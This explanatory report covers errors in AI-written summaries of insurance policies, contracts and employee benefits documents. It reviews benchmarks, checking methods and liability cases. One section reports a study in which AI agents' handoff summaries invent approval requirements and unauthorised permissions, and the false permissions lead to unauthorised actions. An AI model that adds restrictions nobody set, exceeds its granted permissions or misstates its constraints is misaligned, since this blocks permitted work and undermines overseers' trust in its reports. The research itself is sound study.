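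"Covers burst pipes" could be read as "always covers burst pipes", in which case the sentence fails the support test too. Researchers differ on how literally to read general statements.

A summary can also mislead readers even if it keeps every provision. A word-for-word copy of the policy passes the support and retention tests, but when Schwarcz and colleagues gave homeowners the actual clause about fire after an earthquake, only 37 per cent judged the cover correctly. Results on the outcome test therefore depend on the reader as well as the text.

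The retention test, taken literally, rules out any summary, because nearly every clause in a policy changes the outcome for somebody. Evaluators therefore have to decide which omissions matter most, and they can't do that by counting omissions.

### Equal error counts, unequal losses

Suppose an insurer sends a summary with one error to 10,000 homeowners. The error is the missing vacancy exclusion. Each year 200 of the owners leave home for more than 30 days and would have paid £100 extra for a policy that covers long absences, had they known they needed one. One in a hundred of these owners has a pipe burst after day 30, at a cost of £30,000. The expected loss for each owner who receives the summary is:

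0.02 × (0.01 × £30,000 − £100) = £4

That makes £40,000 a year for the whole group. The £100 is subtracted because the misled owners saved the extra premium.

Now suppose the summary describes the exclusion correctly but gives the limit for replacing locks as £600 when it is £500. Each year, this error leads ten owners to choose a more expensive locksmith and lose £100 each, for a total of £1,000, or 10p per owner when averaged over all owners. Both summaries contain one error, but the error in the first costs readers 40 times as much.

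A summary that gave the vacancy limit as 14 days could do as much damage as the one that left the exclusion out. If 200 owners each paid £200 for a house-sitter they did not need, they would lose £40,000 in total. The insurer would probably never hear about these losses, whereas it would see the two refused claims a year that result from leaving out the exclusion.

All these figures are invented, but they show that an error rate doesn't measure how many readers an error affects, what those readers would otherwise have done, or how much they lose by acting differently.

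### Claims that the document does not support

Arbel and Becher tested AI contract summaries in 2023, when the technology was much weaker. *How Smart Are Smart Readers* reports that the summaries were 66.9 per cent shorter than the contracts, saved almost 15 minutes of reading, and lowered the reading level from college to fifth grade. Arbel and Becher concluded that the summaries did this "without considerably compromising the essential information", although some misstated legal terms or misled the reader. They thought the tools were good enough for everyday transactions in which nobody would hire a lawyer.

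That may be right, since most consumers would otherwise read nothing. But the length figure does not show whether the missing two-thirds was repetition or included something like the vacancy exclusion. Readers may also be more likely to trust a wrong statement when the text is easier to read.

Vectara, which sells software for detecting AI errors, applies the support test on a much larger scale. It has models summarize more than 7,700 articles from ten fields, including law and finance, in no more than a fifth of the original length. The longest articles run to about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, meaning that it contains something the article does not support.

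Among the models of late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent. Several more powerful models did worse, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 above 10 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6 per cent. Rates rose with the length and difficulty of the article, so they may be higher for insurance policies. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The software that assigns the labels also makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limitations of such detectors and propose an AI judge that works from human-annotated examples. A better judge would not fix the larger problem that hallucination rates don't measure omissions, so a model can lower its rate by skipping difficult clauses it might have gotten wrong.

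*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on 510 real commercial agreements in which experts had marked 41 types of clause, such as liability caps and renewal terms. Each model had to find every clause and report its content. When the models located a clause correctly, they misreported its content 50.9 to 56.5 per cent of the time. The error rate was 65 to 74 per cent for numbers and obligations, and 29 to 35 per cent for dates and deadlines.

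These rates are probably too high. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the experts' annotation under strict rules, and marked the answer wrong if either one included an exception that the other left out. The judge did not see the contract, so if a model correctly reported an exception that the annotators had left out of their extract, the judge would have counted it as an error. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, because the same judge marked every model.

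GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same error rate, 51.8 and 52.1 per cent. Most of their errors concerned the scope of a clause, but the rest differed. Qwen more often left out a condition (23.7 per cent of its errors) than added one (about 3.5 per cent), while GPT-5.2 more often added one (21 per cent) than left one out (about 5 per cent). In the burst-pipe case, an omission like Qwen's would drop the vacancy exclusion, while an addition like GPT-5.2's would make it stricter than it is in the policy.

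Yadav and Gurugubelli consider it safer for a summary to add conditions than to omit them where a missed obligation creates liability, because a reviewer can see an added condition and reject it. This assumes that the reviewer checks the summary against the contract. A homeowner who reads only the summary may never file a claim if it lists an exclusion that isn't in the policy.

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall accuracy of the four models at deciding whether a clause was present, at 89 per cent, but it missed more than half of the clauses that contained numbers. These results do not measure summaries directly, because the models had a list of clauses to look for, while a model that writes a summary must also choose what to mention.

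### Qualifiers and conditions that disappear

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in financial summaries into ten types, including wrong numbers, swapped names, lost negatives and invented causes. Two other types matter particularly for contracts. The first is omitting a qualifier, which makes a tentative statement definite, as when "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". The second is over-generalisation, which widens a narrow statement. In the paper's example, the use of digital advice rose 12 per cent among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter, and a summary might report a rise everywhere.

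Insurance policies are full of conditions and words like "may", which a summary can easily drop. For example, "We may pay for a hotel if we agree the cost in advance" becomes "we pay for a hotel". GPT-3 over-generalised in the same way when it dropped the word "consumer" from its explanation of a tablet licence.

The taxonomy classifies these losses as unsupported claims, which is sensible because the shortened sentence states a broader promise than the original. It therefore catches some omissions that a looser support test would miss, but not the complete omission of a provision. If a summary never mentions hotels, it contains no claim about them to mark as false.

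Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY had an AI model write 200 short financial texts designed to provoke particular errors. GPT-4.1 then judged each summary twice, and a summary counted as a hallucination if either verdict was adverse. This design suits the team's purpose of comparing detection methods, but it cannot show how often summaries of ordinary documents lose a qualifier, because the texts were written to provoke errors.

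*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on Korean court decisions, includes an example of a summary that is accurate but incomplete. The summary correctly stated that a contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the capacity to make decisions, but it left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. The expert annotator rejected the summary and called the omission "a retention failure rather than a hallucination failure". Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, accepted the summary.

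The best counts of omissions come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) examined AI summaries of hospital stays. Its software learned which sentences in a medical record clinicians usually carry over into a summary, then listed the important ones that the AI had left out. Two doctors reviewed the lists for 25 admissions without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary.

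An omission counted if either doctor confirmed it, so requiring both to agree might have produced a lower number. But the doctors saw only the candidates on the lists, so the number may have left out other omissions. Summarizing a hospital record is similar to summarizing a contract, because the summary has to keep the few details in a long document that change what should happen next.

Omissions are also harder for an AI judge to notice, which affects how far readers can trust the other error rates. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a clean note and a copy with one planted error. They asked AI judges to score both notes and measured how often the flawed copy scored lower, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but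 only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

If general AI judges have the same weakness with contracts, studies that rely on them and insurers that use them to test their own summaries will undercount the errors that leave an owner without cover.

### When the contract is silent

Readers often ask about something the contract does not mention. The correct answer is that the contract has no such term, but models have difficulty producing it.

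*ContractNLI* is a collection of contracts in which annotators marked whether given statements follow from the contract, contradict it or are not mentioned in it. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) reports how open models performed on it. Of about 900 unmentioned statements, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 reported here wrongly classified 289 as following from the contract and 101 as contradicting it. A larger version, with 26 billion parameters, wrongly classified 143 as following from the contract. Size seems to help, but the larger model might well still tell a tenant who asks that she has a right her lease never mentions.

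Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026), in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, wrote 58 scenarios and applied each to ten life insurance contracts. In one scenario, the insured person dies by suicide 13 months after the policy began. Nine of the contracts exclude suicide for 24 months and the tenth for only 12, so the correct answer depends on the contract. Three models read the contracts and classified every scenario as covered, denied or not applicable (the contract has no clause on the matter). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 88 per cent of the 580 cases, ChatGPT-5.3 in 73 per cent and Gemini 3 in 65 per cent.

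The three models made 430 errors in total. Mridul and colleagues list the five commonest types, and subtraction gives the sixth.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Errors | What the owner would wrongly expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Denied | 207 | Usually nothing |
| Not applicable | Covered | 126 | Too much cover |
| Covered | Denied | 30 | Too little cover |
| Covered | Not applicable | 30 | Too little cover |
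| Denied | Covered | 23 | Too much cover |
| Denied | Not applicable | 14 | Usually nothing |

In nearly half of the errors, the model treated something as refused when the contract did not mention it. All three models made this error when an owner wanted to borrow against a policy that had no clause about loans. Strictly, the contract did not deny the loan, but the owner could not have one either way. Mridul and colleagues themselves treat both refusal and silence as a lack of protection when they assess a policy from the customer's side.

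If "denied" and "not applicable" count as the same answer, 209 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 25 to 12 per cent. The models overstated the cover in 149 of these errors and understated it in 60. They denied a covered claim outright in only 30 of 1,740 cases. Some of the overstatements would do little harm. For example, one scenario made sense only for a joint policy, and ChatGPT marked nearly all the contracts as covering it, but the owner of an ordinary policy would never ask about it.

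Answers that understate coverage can also mislead. In one scenario, the insured person dies in a car accident after drinking, and the beneficiary claims an accidental death benefit. Most of the contracts have no alcohol exclusion, so the ordinary death benefit is still payable and the benchmark's label is "covered". Many of the models' answers were "denied" or "not applicable". The label is debatable because these contracts offer no separate accidental death benefit. But a beneficiary who read "denied" might not realise that they could still claim the ordinary death benefit.

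Asking several models would not have solved the problem. All three gave the same wrong answer in 33 of the 580 cases.

The ten contracts were fictional and simplified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted them, and an insurance expert on the team checked them. Real policies are longer and less consistent. Claude also helped draft the scenarios and then got the best score, so its lead over the other models may come partly from having helped write the test. The models also received tidy descriptions of each event, whereas a real customer may leave out the decisive fact, as Kenseth did with her earlier operation.

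Models may make these errors because they know what contracts usually contain. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked models to infer it from the rest. The models succeeded nearly nine times in ten. Arbel and Hoffman see this ability as useful to courts that have to fill a gap in a contract. It is also a risk in summaries, because a model that can predict the usual term may supply it where the contract has an unusual one or none. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models in their study did this with numbers, replacing the actual liability cap with a typical one.

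### From single rules to the right payment

An insurance claim usually depends on many rules, so small error rates add up. *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, measures this with 3,780 motor, property and health claims, which involve an average of about 23 rules each. Six models judged every rule separately, then decided whether the insurer should pay and how much.

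GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate on single rules, with 95.5 per cent right, but it got every rule right in only 36.9 per cent of the claims. If errors occur independently, the chance of 23 correct answers in a row is 0.955²³, or about 35 per cent, which is close to the observed result. Accuracy on a whole policy can therefore be much lower than accuracy on a single clause.

The models did better at deciding whether to pay, because that does not require every rule to be right. They made the correct decision in 74 to 80 per cent of claims, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 per cent.

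In about half to two-thirds of all claims, the model reached the right decision despite getting at least one rule wrong. An insurer that looks only at the result might not mind, but a customer may act on the explanation. Suppose an assistant correctly tells the owner that the policy will not pay for the burst pipe, but gives the heating as the reason instead of the vacancy exclusion. Next winter the owner leaves the heating on, goes away for ten weeks and is again not covered for a burst pipe.

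Exclusions were a particular weakness in property insurance. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion in 44 per cent of the relevant claims. The researchers also altered selected facts in each claim and tested the models on the broader questions of eligibility, cause of loss and coverage. When the change should have reversed the answer, models that had been right about the original claim were wrong about the altered one 29 to 40 per cent of the time. Policyholders often ask this kind of question. For example, an owner may know that the policy covers burst pipes but want to know whether spending ten weeks abroad makes a difference.

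The correct answers came from formulas written by insurance experts. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the claim files, which might have given that model an advantage, but when DeepSeek wrote them instead, no model's accuracy on payment decisions changed by more than about one percentage point. Four experts reviewed roughly a tenth of the material without seeing the answers and agreed with 97 per cent of the payment decisions.

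The experts had the text of every rule, but the researchers left those texts out when they asked the models for a payment decision, so the gap between 97 and 80 per cent does not measure the difference between people and AI. Stronger models have also appeared since. However, the claim files were complete and consistent, which real ones often are not, so the task may have been easier than it is in practice. The study looks only at how insurers handle claims after a loss, whereas owners who rely on a summary usually do so earlier, when they choose a policy or plan a trip, and nobody has assembled a file for them.

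### Readers who have only the summary

The outcome test needs a reader who sees only the summary. In one recent experiment, these readers are AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks using software tools. When an agent runs out of working memory, it writes a summary of the task so far. The system then deletes most of the history, and a fresh copy of the agent continues from the summary.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied whether handoff summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the record does not support. Every simulated task had a ledger of what the agent could do, which served as the binding document. In one task, the ledger allowed the agent to publish release notes without approval. After the system rejected its request to publish to the wrong place, the agent wrote in its summary that it needed explicit approval to publish the notes.

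Chu tested two small open models on new tasks and counted the unsupported statements in about 1,000 summaries from each.

| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because two AI readers examined only the summaries in which a simple program had flagged suspicious sentences, and a statement counted only if both readers considered it unsupported. In a separate check of 60 items from an earlier round, Chu, who did not see the AI labels, identified six of the seven cases that the AI readers had confirmed and 12 others that they had not confirmed.

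Both models invented restrictions more often than permissions, but the false permissions had clearer effects. To measure these effects, Chu restarted the second agent from the same point with the false sentence replaced by harmless filler. Removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48 runs. Chu chose the 120-run comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. For restrictions, the test Chu planned in advance found no significant effect (p = 0.58). A follow-up test found a significant effect (p = 0.027), which Chu describes as fragile.

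The release-notes task suggests why removing a false restriction from a summary may not be enough. The second agent asked for approval in all four runs with the original summary and in all four runs with filler in place of the false sentence. It stopped asking only when the summary stated that publishing the notes needed no approval. Similarly, a homeowner may still not know that a limit is 30 days after "the limit is 14 days" is deleted from a leaflet.

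In an earlier set of tasks, most of the invented restrictions appeared after the agent reasoned that an ordinary action needed approval. The agents' instructions contained a vague line, "Some actions need approval." Replacing that line with an explanation of where approval requirements come from reduced unsupported restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent of summaries on new tasks. An insurer that tells its chatbot "exclusions may apply" could conceivably cause the same problem, though nobody has tested this with insurance.

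The agents in these tests were small models doing office and programming tasks, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how people use a summary. The agents had only the summary, whereas a homeowner might ignore the leaflet, phone the insurer, or ask a neighbour. Such choices affect the expected loss, which was calculated on the assumption that 2 per cent of owners would have bought different cover if the summary had been right. Doubling that share would double the loss.

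Only an experiment with consumers could test the assumption that omissions in a summary affect their decisions. Researchers could give some homeowners a correct AI summary and others the same summary with the exclusion for vacant homes left out, then offer both groups a choice of policies before a long trip. Schwarcz and colleagues came close to this when they showed homeowners real policy clauses, but they asked only whether a loss was covered, not what the homeowners would have done about it.

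## Checking an AI-written benefits summary before it is issued

An administrator can check a summary plan description (SPD) before anyone relies on it, which is rarely possible with a chatbot's answers. Brokers, software vendors and the outside firms that help run benefit plans now sell AI tools that write SPDs almost instantly. The law firm Haynes Boone warned in *AI-Generated SPDs* (2026) that these texts may omit disclosures that ERISA requires, misstate who is eligible or differ from the plan. The administrator remains responsible for an SPD written by software, and it must still meet ERISA's standard of accuracy.

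Suppose an employer amends its health plan to cover 20 physical therapy visits a year instead of 30, starting January 1, 2027. The amendment allows 40 visits after surgery if a doctor orders the therapy within 60 days of the operation. A definition 50 pages earlier limits "surgery" to operations that require an overnight hospital stay. An AI tool drafts the summary as "We cover 20 physical therapy visits a year, or 40 after surgery." The draft omits both the 60-day deadline and the overnight-stay requirement.

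The table follows this SPD from the amendment to the participant.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who can catch it | What record proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer signs the amendment | The tool receives an unsigned draft or last year's plan | The lawyer who holds the signed text | The signed amendment and a dated list of the files the tool received |
| The tool writes the SPD | It drops the 60-day deadline | Staff who run automated checks | The original draft, the model's version and the result of each check |
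| A benefits specialist reviews the draft | The specialist skims it | A second reviewer who rechecks a sample | The marked-up draft, the reasons for dismissing any warning and a dated approval |
| The administrator publishes the SPD | The tool rewrites the text after approval | An employee who compares the published and approved files | A locked file with a version number |
| The administrator delivers it | Some participants get an old version or nothing | Staff who compare the delivery log with the list of participants | A log of who received which version, when and how |
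| A participant asks for a paper copy | The system prints a different text | The employee who answers the request | The request and a copy of what the administrator sent |

### Linking each sentence to its source clause

The simplest check is to make the tool attach the relevant plan clauses to every sentence it writes. A reviewer can then compare each sentence with its clauses instead of searching the whole plan. *Terminators* (2025) describes AI agents that must similarly give a source for every term they extract from terms of service.

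The difficulty is finding the clause that decides coverage. Ordinary search software looks for passages on the same topic, but that clause is often somewhere else. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of an insulin pump. A search finds passages about diabetes education, while the deciding rule is more likely to be a short paragraph about medical equipment.

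One team trained a model on passages that about 20 certified medical coding specialists had marked as decisive for coverage in 172 health plan documents. The model takes a procedure's description and a candidate passage, and estimates the probability that the passage decides whether the procedure is covered. It keeps passages that score above 25 per cent, up to a fixed number, and the team recommends human review if none qualifies. In a test on seven other plans, GPT-4.1 judged coverage correctly for 82 per cent of procedures when it read the entire plan document and 92 per cent when it read only the selected passages.

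In the physical therapy example, a link to the amendment would show the reviewer the 60-day deadline but not the definition of "surgery". The administrator could also list every plan clause that the draft doesn't cite. That list would include the definition, but also perhaps hundreds of clauses that a summary can safely leave out. A tool can also link a false sentence to a real clause, so the reviewer would still need to compare the two.

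### Testing whether the clause supports the sentence

A separate AI model can check whether each sentence's linked clauses support it. *Terminators* includes a verifier that labels a term "supported" if the source directly mentions or clearly implies it, and "contradicted" if the term conflicts with or misrepresents the source.

The result depends on how strictly the model applies the test. Under a strict reading, a sentence fails if the clause could be true and the sentence false for any participant. "40 after surgery" fails because a doctor might order the therapy on day 75. A lenient judge might accept it because both texts mention surgery and 40 visits. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges were often little better than chance at detecting a missing fact, so an administrator should not rely on this test to find omissions.

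*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype meant to show what a summary leaves out. A deposition is a transcript of sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, often hundreds of pages long. An AI model extracts the key facts from the transcript, each with page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary.

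Lawyers can use the list to improve one summary or to choose between two. When they compare two, colours show which facts appear in both and which appear in only one. The prototype also assesses each citation for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, a summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony confirmed the $10 million but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as accurate but insufficient.

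For an SPD, the list would include the 60-day deadline as a missing fact, provided the model had extracted it from the plan. If the model overlooks a condition when extracting facts, the reviewer gets no warning. Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on nine depositions but did not test it with lawyers, so it is unknown whether it helps them find more errors.

### Running scenarios through the summary and the plan

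Another approach is to answer the same questions from both texts. One model uses only the draft, and a benefits specialist or a second model uses the plan. For the physical therapy benefit, the questions should include scenarios that meet each condition and scenarios that don't. In this table, each participant attends 35 sessions in a year.

| Scenario | Visits covered, from the draft | Visits covered, from the plan |
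|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 20 | 20 |
| Overnight stay, therapy ordered on day 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Overnight stay, therapy ordered on day 75 | 35 | 20 |
| Outpatient operation, therapy ordered on day 30 | 35 | 20 |

At $120 a visit, a participant in either of the last two rows would face an unexpected bill of $1,800. Unlike a support test, the comparison reveals both omissions and what each could cost.

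Farzi and colleagues describe a similar method that Xu and Ashley used on summaries of court cases. An AI model wrote questions, and Xu and Ashley compared its answers from a human-written summary with its answers from an AI-written one. An SPD check would use the plan instead of the human-written summary. The questions also have to come from the plan, because a model that reads only the draft is unlikely to write a question about a deadline the draft leaves out.

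This check misses any condition that no scenario tests. If AI models answer the scenarios from both the summary and the plan, they may also misread the two texts in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. A specialist should therefore decide the correct answers under the plan for at least the most expensive scenarios.

### Translating the plan into formal logic

A logic program can search all combinations of facts instead of a list of scenarios, but it needs the plan translated into formal rules first. Amazon sells a service that does this translation, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An AI model splits a policy into passages and turns each one into variables and rules. Experts can inspect the rules in structured English and run test cases, including ones the software generates.

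For the physical therapy benefit, the rules would be roughly:

- If the operation required an overnight stay and the doctor ordered therapy within 60 days, the limit is 40.
- Otherwise, the limit is 20.

According to the draft, the limit is 40 after any surgery. A program called a solver searches for a case that fits the rules but makes this claim false. It would find one quickly, such as an overnight stay with therapy ordered on day 75. The service labels a claim valid if it is true in every case the rules allow, and invalid if it is false in every case. If the claim is true in some cases and false in others, as here, the service gives an example of each.

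Amazon's example is a park's fee policy. A visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that it is not. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a discount, and the solver found a combination that costs just under $35.34. Two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had accepted the chatbot's answer.

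The service is very cautious. Three AI models translate each statement separately, and by default the service gives a verdict only if their translations agree. In one test it confirmed only 169 of 1,131 correct statements, or 14.9 per cent. It also confirmed 10 of 558 statements that did not follow from the policy, so 5.6 per cent of its confirmations were wrong. An and colleagues report 99.4 per cent "soundness" because they count those 10 errors as a share of all decisions, not just confirmations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same statements without a solver, confirmed 622 of the correct ones, and 7.3 per cent of its confirmations were wrong. If the service performed similarly on an SPD with 200 correct sentences, people would still have to check about 170 of them.

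The weak point is the translation into logic. *FOL-Proof* (2026) warns that a well-formed logical sentence can still misrepresent the original, and that AI models often mistranslate. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate the logic back into ordinary language, formalize it again and check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. This can expose an inconsistent translation, but if the first version drops the 60-day deadline, the later ones may lack it too, and the check will then miss the omission.

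In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, IBM researchers Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had one AI model write a logic program for each policy and others extract the facts from each question. How well this worked depended heavily on the kind of rule. With the three larger models they tested, the method calculated 94 to 100 per cent of airline baggage costs correctly, while the same models got at most 38 per cent right by reading the policy directly. On income tax, the method got only 31 per cent right with every model. Such uniform scores suggest that the tax program had gaps, and the researchers acknowledge that their translations did not always cover the whole policy. The method brought no clear benefit for workplace conduct rules, which depend on judgement. A benefits term such as "medically necessary" would be similarly hard to translate into logic.

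Pokharel and colleagues also used a model to turn health plan documents into rules, which gave the correct coverage decision for 87 per cent of procedures. In 73.5 per cent of the errors, the model had left a relevant attribute out of a rule. A checking tool can therefore have the same kind of omission as the summary it checks.

### CARE and its statistical guarantee

An administrator cannot tell from any of these checks how many errors remain. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem for medical summaries. It flags doubtful sentences in an AI summary and source sentences that the summary has probably omitted, and it sets the sensitivity of both kinds of flag to keep missed errors below a chosen limit.

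To find unsupported statements, CARE has an AI judge rate each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). It averages the ratings and flags the sentence if the average is at or below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more errors but gives the reviewer more sentences to check.

CARE sets the threshold with calibration documents, whose errors are already labelled. It uses the lowest threshold that satisfies this rule:

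(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration documents, k is the number that contain at least one unflagged error, and α is the limit. With 99 documents and a limit of 5 per cent, k can be at most 4, because (4 + 1) / 100 is exactly 5 per cent. If seven documents contain an unflagged error at a threshold of 0.4, five at 0.5 and four at 0.6, CARE would choose 0.6.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the new document as if it contained an unflagged error. If the new document comes from the same population as the 99, it is no more likely than any of them to be difficult. So, on average, at most 5 per cent of new documents will contain an unflagged error. With fewer than 19 calibration documents, no threshold can satisfy a 5 per cent limit, even if k is zero.

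CARE needs two thresholds for omissions, because it flags a source sentence only if the sentence seems both important and absent from the summary. It tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most, and stops when a pair fails a statistical test. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that leaves the least to read. This gives 95 per cent confidence that CARE misses, on average, no more than the permitted share of a document's omissions. A limit of 15 per cent requires at least 19 calibration documents, and by the same formula a limit of 5 per cent would require at least 59.

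Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five collections of medical and biomedical texts with a limit of 15 per cent. On average, CARE failed to flag an unsupported sentence in 5.7 to 12.8 per cent of new documents and missed 2.0 to 10.4 per cent of a document's omissions. But in the three collections of long documents, it flagged 62 to 72 per cent of the source sentences for review and still missed at least one omission in 56 to 94 per cent of the documents. Checking a short SPD against a long plan would probably present the same problem. The limit also gives every omission equal weight, whether it costs a participant $1,800 or nothing.

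The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the calibration documents. Suppose an administrator calibrates CARE on 99 SPDs with routine changes to copayments and visit limits, and the employer then replaces its pension formula with individual accounts, as CIGNA did. The AI judge might handle the conversion poorly and rate a sentence like "the full value of the benefit" as supported. The 5 per cent figure would no longer apply, and the administrator would have to recalibrate with labelled examples of similar conversions, which may not exist.

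Even without such a change, the guarantee applies on average across documents, not to each type of document. If 5 of every 100 SPDs describe an unusual amendment, CARE could miss an error in all five and still meet the limit.

It is also relative to the labels, which came from another AI model, GPT-5. On 46 documents that clinicians also labelled, CARE flagged 88 per cent of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported. Benefits specialists would have to label SPDs in a similar way. Few employers have 99 SPDs, though a vendor with many clients might. The team did not test CARE on benefits documents, so its performance on them is unknown.

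### What reviewers do with the flags

In a small study, three clinicians did 75 reviews of medical summaries, about half of them with CARE. Without it, they highlighted 50.4 per cent of the omissions. With it, 79.0 per cent were either highlighted by the clinicians or flagged by CARE, including flags the clinicians didn't act on. Reviews took about the same time either way, a little over 11 minutes each. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE, so there is no good evidence that the flags improved the final text.

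Links to the original text may have a similar limitation. *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) presents a reading interface for terms of service. The interface summarizes each point in at most 12 words, links the summary to the original clause and uses colour to show whom the clause favours and how relevant it is to the reader. It explains difficult phrases with definitions and invented examples. The team checked 113 of these examples and found one error. Under the terms, users do not gain ownership of content they download, but the example indicated that they might lose ownership of content they upload.

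Twenty people read the terms of two websites for ten minutes each, one with TermSight and the other with an ordinary document reader that had a table of contents. Nineteen preferred TermSight, and participants found it easier to read and navigate. But they answered an average of 2.00 out of six comprehension questions correctly with TermSight and 2.15 without it, which is not a meaningful difference. The Language Interaction Lab's blog post about the study, *TermSight*, reports that reading was easier but omits the comprehension scores.

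The amount of text may explain the result. TermSight marked 172 points in one site's terms as relevant to the reader, but the questions depended on only six. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the short summaries may have distracted people from the original or left too much out.

Six participants compared the summaries with the original text to decide how far to trust them. One checked early on, was satisfied, and relied on the summaries much more after that. A specialist reviewing a summary plan description could easily do the same and miss an error on page 40. Choosing sentences at random for close checking would help, as would planting a few known errors in a practice draft to see how many the reviewer finds.

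### Freezing the text and keeping the records

Haynes Boone asks employers whether they could prove exactly which document a participant received on a particular date. Many AI tools update their content continuously, which makes that difficult to prove. The administrator needs to save the approved text itself in a locked file, not just the instructions given to the tool, because the same model may produce different wording next time and the vendor may replace the model. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, will reveal any later change. If the tool tailors the SPD to each participant, the administrator has to keep every version.

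Participants and beneficiaries are also entitled to a paper copy of the SPD if they ask in writing, even if the administrator normally delivers documents electronically. If a website tool writes new text for each visitor, there is no fixed SPD to print. Putting the SPD online is not enough either, because the administrator must be able to show that it used a delivery method ERISA permits.

These records may help the participant. Suppose "40 after surgery" gets through review and the administrator corrects it in May. A participant who had an outpatient operation in March can use the delivery log to show that she had only the uncorrected version when she planned her therapy. A record that a reviewer dismissed the software's warning about the sentence without explanation would be evidence of carelessness, much like the Aon Hewitt employee's ignored question about Sullivan's insurance.

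An administrator still has reason to keep records. PLANSPONSOR's *AI Enters ERISA's Document-Heavy World, Promising Benefits and Revealing Risks* explains that courts routinely examine how fiduciaries reached a decision as well as what they decided. Without records, an administrator would be in Air Canada's position, unable to show that it had taken any care. Marcia Wagner, a benefits lawyer quoted in the article, says that relying on a tool "cannot be an assurance that the duty of prudence is satisfied".

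The records should still be accurate. In October 2025, the law firm Nixon Peabody advised against using AI-generated records of plan committee meetings because they may contain mistakes and the other side may obtain them in a lawsuit. It recommended minutes written by a person. For the same reasons, reviewers should write their own explanations when they dismiss a warning.

Much of this evidence may be on the vendor's computers. Haynes Boone suggests asking vendors whether they can reproduce every past version, how they track corrections, whether the employer can audit their accuracy checks and whether they will cover the cost of mistakes. An employer that changes vendors should get its own copies first, since a participant may not discover an error until years later.

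## Who should bear the loss: the cases compared

An administrator can check a benefits summary carefully and still publish a mistake. If a reader then loses money, a court has to decide whether the reader should bear the loss. The table compares eleven disputes in which a reader, or a reader's family, sought money because of a wrong summary or answer.

| Case | Who wrote it | Did the law require it? | Did the reader have the binding document? | Disclaimer | Harm shown | Who paid |
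|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Employer, as plan administrator | Yes | Probably not | Not at issue | Fraud and mistake, no individual loss | Employer's plan |
| Kenseth | Insurer's phone representative | No | Yes, unread | Yes | $77,974 in bills, loss still to prove | Undecided, sent back |
| Sullivan-Mestecky | Employer's contractor | No | Unclear | Not at issue | Lost chance to insure, still to prove | Undecided, sent back |
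| Fittro | Insurer | Yes | No | Yes | None needed | Insurer |
| Humphrey (California) | Insurer | Yes | Probably not | Yes | None needed | Insurer |
| Lee | Insurer | Not decisive | No | Not at issue | None needed | Insurer |
| Humphreys (Arkansas) | Insurer | Not decisive | Probably not | Yes | Not decisive | Reader's widow |
| Hertz | Insurer | No | Probably not | Yes | Not decisive | Reader |
| T-Mobile | Insurer's agent | No | Probably not | Yes | One employee's declaration | Insurer, amount left open |
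| Moffatt | Airline, through its chatbot | No | Airline never produced it | None proved | Extra fare | Airline |
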